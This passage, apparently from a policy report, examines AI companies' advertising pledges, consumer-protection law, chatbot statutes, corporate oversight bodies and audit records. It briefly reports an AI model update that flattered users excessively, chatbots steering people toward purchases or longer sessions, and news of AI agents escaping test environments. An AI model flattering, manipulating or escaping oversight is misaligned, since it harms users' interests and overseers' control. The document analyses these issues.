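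So far the pledge has probably cost Anthropic little revenue. An Emarketer analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said that Claude had a solid base of business users but couldn't compete as a consumer product. Businesses are unlikely to want ads in the tools their staff use. Emarketer's forecast puts Claude's weekly audience in the United States at 18% of ChatGPT's. If Claude's ads earned 18% of ChatGPT's December ad run rate of $3 billion, they would bring in about $540 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that pace, ads would add less than 1% to its revenue, and they might drive away some customers who chose Claude because it had none.

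This rough estimate leaves out how quickly the sum could grow. OpenAI reportedly aims to make $100 billion from ads in 2030. If it did, and Claude still had 18% of ChatGPT's audience, the pledge would cost Anthropic about $18 billion a year, more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by Rijo's count, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

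If a rule has held only when obeying it has cost the company money, Anthropic's pledge has barely been tested. OpenAI's refusal to carry political ads during the midterm elections may have cost more relative to the size of its advertising business. Google's ban on selling positions and WhatsApp's pledge have much longer records.

### Perplexity drew back while Google moved closer

Perplexity, an AI search company, went in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It began testing ads in November 2024 as sponsored follow-up questions, which were labelled. By February 2026 it was phasing them out, and its executives told the Financial Times that ads could make people doubt the answers. As of May, Qiu and Mei listed shopping but no ads among its commercial features.

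Perplexity's decision to drop ads supports the argument that a company can have good business reasons to avoid them. It is weaker evidence that the company acted on principle, because Perplexity had a much smaller audience to sell to advertisers than Google or OpenAI and so gave up less. Dropping ads also doesn't prevent a company from trying them again.

Google never pledged to keep ads out of its Gemini app, though its executives' statements were close enough to a pledge that some readers thought it had. In December 2025 Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Dan Taylor, who runs Google's ads business worldwide, called the report "inaccurate" and said Google had "no current plans" for them, according to Search Engine Journal. The following month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google didn't have "any plans" for ads in Gemini (Heath,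 2026). He found it interesting that OpenAI had turned to ads so early and suggested, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue."

Heise's *Google* quotes Hassabis as explaining that people who rely on a personal assistant want to be sure its recommendations are "unbiased and unadulterated". That is close to Anthropic's argument, and Heise concluded that Gemini "will remain ad-free". 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads* called the remark part of a "commitment" for the foreseeable future. But Hassabis had made no commitment, and having no plans for ads now does not stop Google from making them later.

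By April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, had said the company was open to ads in Gemini, and that formats that worked in its AI search could carry over. In late November, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build ads for Gemini. According to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026), the director would develop models that combine clues from several messages to work out when someone may be about to buy something, then match that person with advertisers' offers. Google also wants paid content to be safe and clearly distinguishable.

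After the Bureau asked about the listing, Google changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" and left the description unchanged. It declined to comment and referred the Bureau to its remarks from April. Google hasn't announced when or where ads might appear, or whether paying subscribers would see them.

Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, accuses Google of breaking its public privacy commitments and blames falling revenue from traditional search. The accusation goes too far if it rests on Google's statements that it had no plans for ads, since those were not commitments. The explanation is doubtful, because Google claims that its AI Overviews earn as much from ads as ordinary results do. Google may instead have seen ChatGPT's ad revenue reach $1 billion a year without an obvious loss of users, and concluded that the risk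 was smaller than Hassabis had suggested.

Other companies may reach the same conclusion. The head of Criteo, an online advertising company, predicted in November that many AI platforms would eventually adopt ads, according to Digital Journal's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026). He would benefit from being right, but OpenAI's results and Google's job listing both support his prediction.

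### What a pledge secures, and what a new owner can change

The main advantage of a no-ads pledge is that anyone can see a breach, even a single labelled ad below one of Claude's answers. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is much harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic's promise that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses is no easier to test from the responses alone. But Anthropic has no public system for selling ads, and large-scale secret payments would leave traces in contracts and invoices. Once its shares trade publicly, it will also have to report its revenue regularly, which would make a new source of income worth billions difficult to hide.

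A pledge also changes who works at the company. In 2019, Google had an ads team with a revenue target and the standing to ask the search team to help meet it. OpenAI pays staff to find more places for ads and more advertisers to fill them. A company without ads has no staff in such roles to argue every quarter for slightly paler ad labels or a slightly narrower definition of health.

The disadvantage is that users have no other protection if the company drops its pledge. OpenAI has published detailed rules on grief, debt, loan advertisers and political campaigns. If Anthropic accepted ads tomorrow, it would have no published rule about which conversations should stay free of them. WhatsApp's founders never wrote rules for acceptable ads either, since they didn't expect to carry any.

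A new owner can rewrite either a pledge or a set of ad rules, unless a contract or a regulator prevents it. An owner who inherits a working ad system can loosen its rules gradually, as companies with advertising businesses already do. One who inherits a pledge has to build the system first and then show people an ad, which invites headlines about the founders' broken promise. That may be part of why WhatsApp went so long without ads. Sharing users' data with Facebook came sooner, after two and a half years, because it didn't require a change that people would notice while messaging.

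The price investors pay for a company also affects whether it can keep such a pledge. WhatsApp could support itself by charging users a dollar a year when it had a few dozen employees, but Facebook had to recover the $19 billion it paid for the company. Public investors will likewise buy Anthropic's shares at a price that assumes a lot of future revenue. They won't be able to force ads on Claude by themselves, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust will generally elect most of the board. Koum and Acton lost control of their pledge when they sold WhatsApp, but Anthropic's founders plan to raise money without giving up control. If Claude starts to carry ads, some of the people who made the pledge will therefore probably have made that decision.

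## What outsiders can enforce: consumer law, audits and company charters

Anthropic could end its no-ads pledge with a blog post explaining why. OpenAI ended its default block on ads in medical, legal and financial advice with one changelog entry. Neither company needs anyone's permission for such changes. A principle becomes hard to drop quietly only if someone outside management can discover a breach and penalize the company for it. In the United States, the main law that allows this is the ban on deceiving consumers.

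### Broken promises under US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives people if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead someone acting reasonably and that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. If OpenAI let advertisers alter ChatGPT's answers while its website promised that they couldn't, the FTC would have a strong case, because the promise is specific and people rely on it when they ask for recommendations.

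OpenAI's promise to put users' trust before revenue would be much harder to enforce, because courts tend to treat such general statements as sales talk. Deception law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less or to make its promises vaguer. In September 2026, Meta defended itself in a scam-ad case by pointing to what its terms had not promised.

A company may also usually change a promise for the future. The main exception concerns data it has already collected. In a February 2024 post, FTC staff warned that a business cannot collect data under one set of privacy commitments and then "unilaterally renege" on them. They cited Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, which had changed its privacy policy without telling customers or getting their consent so that it could share their data. In a similar 2023 complaint, the agency accused a genetic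 testing company of applying looser sharing rules to people who had already handed over their data.

Suppose a company promises in January not to use health conversations with its assistant to choose ads, then drops the promise on 1 July. If it tells users clearly, it can probably use what they say from July onwards, but it would need their consent to use what they said between January and June.

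The FTC's position on retroactive changes protects promises about data much better than promises about how a product will behave, so it does little for rules on where ads can appear. When OpenAI opened medical and financial conversations to ads, it changed what people would see in future conversations, not what it could do with old ones.

Enforcement is also slow. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, which is why Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019. Users can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state consumer laws let them or their attorney general sue.

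The FTC can demand internal information from a company without first accusing it of anything, a power that users and journalists lack. In September 2025 it sent such demands to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. But the answers go to the agency, which can't publish trade secrets.

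The FTC has since opened a wider investigation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported in September that the investigation had begun over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises CBS and ABC reports, says the agency is looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts and may issue formal demands for information. Neither broadcaster said which conduct the agency was examining. CBS mentioned AI agents that had escaped from test environments, so the investigation may not concern advertising at all.

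PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a proposed FTC policy statement on AI systems that answer questions. If the FTC can treat an undisclosed political slant as a consumer protection matter, an undisclosed commercial slant should fit within the same law more easily.

### Chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. An early version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted version instead opens by requiring companies to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it is human.

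The final law also requires a procedure for handling talk of suicide and, for minors, reminders to take breaks. New York's law is similarly limited. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list it as requiring a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. A company can comply with both laws and still set any target for return visits.

Gluck and Fryc counted 16 chatbot laws in 15 states as of August 2026. Utah's law covers ads within chatbot conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. California enacted the most detailed law on engagement, SB 1119, in September. It is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of its requirements begin in July 2027. The table draws on the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

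| Subject | Rule for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Time | By default, no more than one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Return visits | Notifications off by default; reasonable steps to stop the chatbot discouraging breaks or suggesting the child needs to return often |
| Flattery | Reasonable steps to prevent praise out of proportion to the context |
| Purchases | Reasonable steps to stop the chatbot presenting spending as necessary to keep the relationship |
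| Ads | No targeting based on personal information from chats, with an exception for products the child shows interest in during the session |

Only a parent can change the defaults. A company must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. If this law had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to assess those risks before releasing HH and take reasonable steps against excessive flattery of minors. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it.

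SB 1119's advertising provision is weaker than OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to anyone it believes is under 18, but the provision permits labelled ads based on a child's age, approximate location, device and interest in products. OpenAI could therefore drop its rule for teenagers and still comply with the law.

Lawmakers also weakened the audit provisions before passing the bill. The bill originally required auditors to send every report to California's attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them from 2028 (CalMatters, 2026). Under the final law, the attorney general can request an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Auditors must still certify their results under penalty of perjury, which should discourage false reports, but parents will not be able to compare companies' results.

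### A federal bill on paid answers

In August 2026, US Representative Seth Magaziner introduced a bill that would address answer independence more directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would cover consumer chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users. Companies would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement influenced an answer, including by leaving a brand out, and keep an up-to-date internal register of these arrangements. Users could ask the chatbot whether payment had affected anything it had told them.

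These rules would fill several gaps in the companies' own principles. The bill covers affiliate links, so a shopping assistant couldn't avoid disclosure by taking a commission instead of selling an ad. It also covers system prompts that a sponsor pays for, and it applies to whichever company operates the chatbot. A large travel site that told another company's model to favour certain airlines would have to disclose that.

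An injured user could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. A court could triple the $1,000 if the company had acted knowingly. The $1,000 option matters because a person's losses from one bad recommendation are often too small to justify a lawsuit.

But the bill has a drafting problem. It requires disclosure when an answer relies on retrieved documents or fine-tuning data (examples used to adjust an already trained model) that a third party provided under a commercial arrangement. Some AI companies pay news publishers for articles that their assistants look up while answering, so the requirement might cover many answers that no advertiser influenced. Notices on all of those would make it harder for users to spot answers that an advertiser did influence.

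The bill could also miss model selection. If OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT because it led more conversations towards shopping, no advertiser would have paid for a particular answer. A January 2026 letter from Sen. Markey's office raised the related possibility that a company could pay a developer to train a model more heavily on the company's commercial content. The bill would cover that arrangement, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered the payment.

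The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights would go further and ban paid influence over chatbot answers. A ban would be simpler for users, who wouldn't have to read or interpret notices. But it would raise the same question of proof and need exceptions for cases such as a shoe shop's chatbot recommending the shop's own shoes.

Other federal proposals concentrate on minors. The CHATBOT Act would restrict the use of their data for targeted ads but not ban ads to them, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that would penalise companies for offering minors "addictive" features, including typing bubbles, avatars and the use of personal information from earlier conversations. That definition seems too broad, because it would cover a tutoring chatbot that remembers which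 fractions a child got wrong last week, even if nobody designed it to keep the child talking.

Another measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### European rules on ads and manipulation

The European Union's Digital Services Act contains stronger advertising rules than any US federal law. Online platforms must identify each ad, say who paid for it and give the main reasons a person is seeing it. They may not use sensitive data, such as health data, to profile people for ad targeting, and they may not show minors ads based on profiling. The Act also restricts interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

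These rules less clearly cover chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service, such as Facebook, that stores information from its users and distributes it to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT fits that definition poorly. The Act treats search engines as a separate category. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks, pay for independent audits and publish an archive of their ads once the European Commission designates them, as it has Google Search. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. Designating it as a search engine would not, by itself, subject it to the platform rules on labelling and targeting.

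Even where the rules clearly apply, the definition of an ad can leave large gaps. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok using three pairs of simulated accounts, each a minor and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. They found no sign that TikTok profiled minors for the ads it sold itself. But it matched other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, to minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as it matched formal ads to adults' interests.

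TikTok could do this lawfully because the Act counts something as an ad only if the platform is paid specifically to promote it. The exact ratios are uncertain because the sample was only three pairs of accounts and a language model classified the videos, but the gap in the definition doesn't depend on them. That gap could also matter for assistants, since a company that takes a commission on sales could argue that nobody pays it for promotion.

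Solarova and colleagues note that another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, bans hidden marketing however payment is structured. This is probably the best existing European tool against answers that advertisers have secretly influenced. But it doesn't require platforms to look for hidden marketing, so someone else has to detect it.

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher threshold for a violation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans probably wouldn't cover a companion app that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds by hinting that it has one more thing to say, but they might cover a chatbot that steers people in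 serious financial trouble towards payday loans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission is planning a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces more generally. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and member states must then negotiate the text, so the Act places no obligations on companies yet.

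### Who can overrule management?

A company can also give someone power over its managers. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove those directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the board. Meta is an ordinary company under Zuckerberg's voting control, but it has an Oversight Board of outside experts.

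| Body | Power over management | Does it cover ads or engagement goals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes directors | Only indirectly, through its choice of directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or stop the release of a model | Only if they create a safety or security problem |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects most directors | Only indirectly, through its choice of directors |
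| Meta's Oversight Board | Makes binding rulings on individual posts | No; it can only make recommendations on broader policy |

The legal power to replace directors is extensive. OpenAI's nonprofit board used a similar power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The board could legally overrule management, but it couldn't run the company without the staff and investors who backed Altman. The Foundation also began with nearly the same directors as the business it oversees, so it isn't much of an outside check.

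The Safety and Security Committee has a more usable power, because it can stop one release without dismissing anyone. In September 2024, seven months before it released HH, OpenAI gave the committee the authority to delay launches. That authority did not prevent the release. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy at the time, and a committee can't act on a problem that nobody measures or reports to it.

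Public benefit status adds little protection for users. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the company's interests properly. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors also have wide discretion. OpenAI's directors could defend almost any increase in advertising by arguing that it pays for free access, which is part of the company's mission.

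Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than OpenAI's Foundation directors, but Anthropic's no-ads pledge doesn't give the trustees a vote on ads. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust could still matter a great deal if the directors it elects objected to ads, though nothing in its basic powers obliges them to object.

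Meta must restore or remove a post when its Oversight Board says so, unless that would break the law. But the board's authority is narrow, and it couldn't have ordered Meta to change the points used in its feed ranking or to spend more on removing scam ads.

### Hitzig's alternatives

In the resignation essay that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig rejected the choice between expensive subscriptions and manipulative ads and proposed three other ways to pay for AI or govern it.

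Her first proposal is a cross-subsidy. A business that uses AI for work its employees once did, such as a property website generating listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. She compared this to the US fund that telephone companies pay into so that service stays affordable in rural areas and for poorer households.

The surcharge needed to replace ad revenue is manageable for now. If ads bring OpenAI about $800 million in 2026, out of projected revenue of $35 billion, a surcharge of around 2.3% on everything else it sells would replace that money. If ads brought in $3 billion a year, December's pace, the surcharge would be closer to 9%. But if OpenAI alone added 9% to its prices, some business customers would move to Anthropic or Google. The telephone fund avoids this problem because the government requires all carriers to contribute. A cross-subsidy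 would probably need a similar law, and lawmakers would have to decide how much free use it should cover.

Hitzig's second proposal accepts ads but would give a board binding authority over how companies use personal data for advertising. The board would include independent experts and representatives of users. It would decide which conversation data a company may use for targeted ads, which policy changes count as material and what users must be told. Her precedents include German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies such as Volkswagen, and Meta's Oversight Board, though she acknowledged that critics have questioned its effectiveness.

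Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests for years while workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. Board seats don't help if management conceals what it is doing. User representatives would also be harder to choose than workers' representatives, because ChatGPT has more than a billion users and, judging by Facebook's experience, few of them would vote.

The power to decide what counts as a material change is still the most promising part of the plan. OpenAI's April revision would have been an obvious candidate for review, and a board could have asked for error rates before allowing ads in conversations about medicine and money. Hitzig's board could also have stopped a change in how ads use conversations. But the powers she listed do not include training goals or launch decisions, so it could not have stopped the release of HH.

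Her third proposal is to place users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets members store health data and decide case by case whether to share it with researchers. An elected ethics board reviews the requests.

Medical research involves a limited number of requests, but an ad system makes a decision every time it considers showing an ad, so users would have to give general instructions or let the cooperative decide for them. The company must also read a conversation to answer it, so a trust could control only what else the company does with the text. That would help against ads based on earlier conversations, but less against ads that match the current question, which is how OpenAI reportedly now chooses them.

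### What an auditor would need

All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to tell whether a company keeps its rules. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists asked who had approved the release of the GPT-4o update, which measures it had to pass, what score would have blocked it and what internal reports had said about flattery. They also noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its corrections. Journalists later answered some of these questions, but only by interviewing dozens of employees.

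An auditor of OpenAI's two most important advertising promises would need similar records.

| Record | To check that ads don't influence answers | To check that OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Training objectives | Every reward and its weight, and any link to clicks, sales or ad revenue | Any reward that predicts longer sessions or more return visits |
| Launch criteria | Whether staff see ad revenue when they choose between models | Which measures can approve or block a launch |
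| A/B test results | How often each version, including the losers, mentions products | Session length, messages and return visits for each version |
| Staff incentives | Whether people who train or select models have revenue targets | Whether bonuses or promotions depend on use |
| Search and ranking records | Whether payment changes which sources the model reads | Not needed |

The last row matters because an assistant often searches for documents before it answers. Qiu and Mei point out that payment could influence this search even if the model that writes the answer is neutral. They express the chance that the assistant recommends product x as

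P(x | u, q, s) = Σ_D P(x | u, D, q) · P(D | q, s)

Here u is the user, q is the question, D is the set of documents the search returns, and s is a ranking score that an advertiser's bid can affect. The sum runs over every set of documents the search might return.

Suppose the model recommends a tent in 50% of its answers when it has read a favourable review, and in 10% when it hasn't. If the search finds the review 30% of the time, the model recommends the tent in 22% of answers (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1). If payment raises the review's ranking so that the search finds it 60% of the time, the model recommends the tent in 34% of answers. The model and its instructions haven't changed, so an auditor who examined only those would find nothing wrong. Qiu and Mei note that outsiders usually can't see the ranking scores.

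Access would also make small effects of ads on ChatGPT's answers easier to detect. Outside researchers have found no large effect, but a small one takes many answers to measure. If a brand appeared in 4% of answers with the ad system off and 4.44% with it on, an auditor would need about 33,000 answers in each condition to detect the difference. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting it and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. OpenAI could easily run such a test, and could let an auditor choose the questions.

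This comparison would miss a bias introduced in training, but an auditor could look for one by examining past launch decisions. Suppose OpenAI has made 50 since it began selling ads. The auditor could score the candidates again without any measure of revenue or return visits, and count how often a different version would have won. If that happened 15 times, OpenAI would have to explain each case. A count of zero would mean that commercial measures had made no difference to which versions OpenAI released.

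This would be a better test of the rule on time spent than reading OpenAI's stated goals. The auditor might find that nobody at OpenAI had set a target for time spent, but that the company had decided several launches based on its goal for daily active users. OpenAI would then have kept its rule as written, and the auditor should report both facts.

Some objections to such audits are reasonable. Reward weights and test results are valuable to competitors, so an auditor would have to keep many details confidential. A company that pays its auditor can also choose a lenient one. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing the auditor and publishing a short conclusion on each rule and a list of any records the company refused to provide.

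### What existing law lets people demand

Users can already demand more information about their own data than about the model. Privacy laws in the EU and California let people ask a company what personal information it holds about them and have much of it deleted. Californians can also tell a company to stop selling their information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Someone who suspects that a conversation about debt led to a loan ad could use these rights to look for evidence, though the company's reply may not explain why the ad appeared.

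Some information is available to everyone. SB 243 requires companies to publish their procedures for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require companies that admit minors to publish a child safety policy explaining how they comply with its advertising rules. They will also have to accept incident reports from anyone. In the EU, anyone can search the ad archives of the largest platforms and search engines. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors will be able to sue over false statements in its reports.

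None of this gives a user the right to see reward weights, launch criteria or A/B test results. A person who has been harmed can sue and, if the case lasts long enough, ask the court to order the company to hand over internal documents. The FTC and state attorneys general can demand such records during an investigation, without waiting for a trial.
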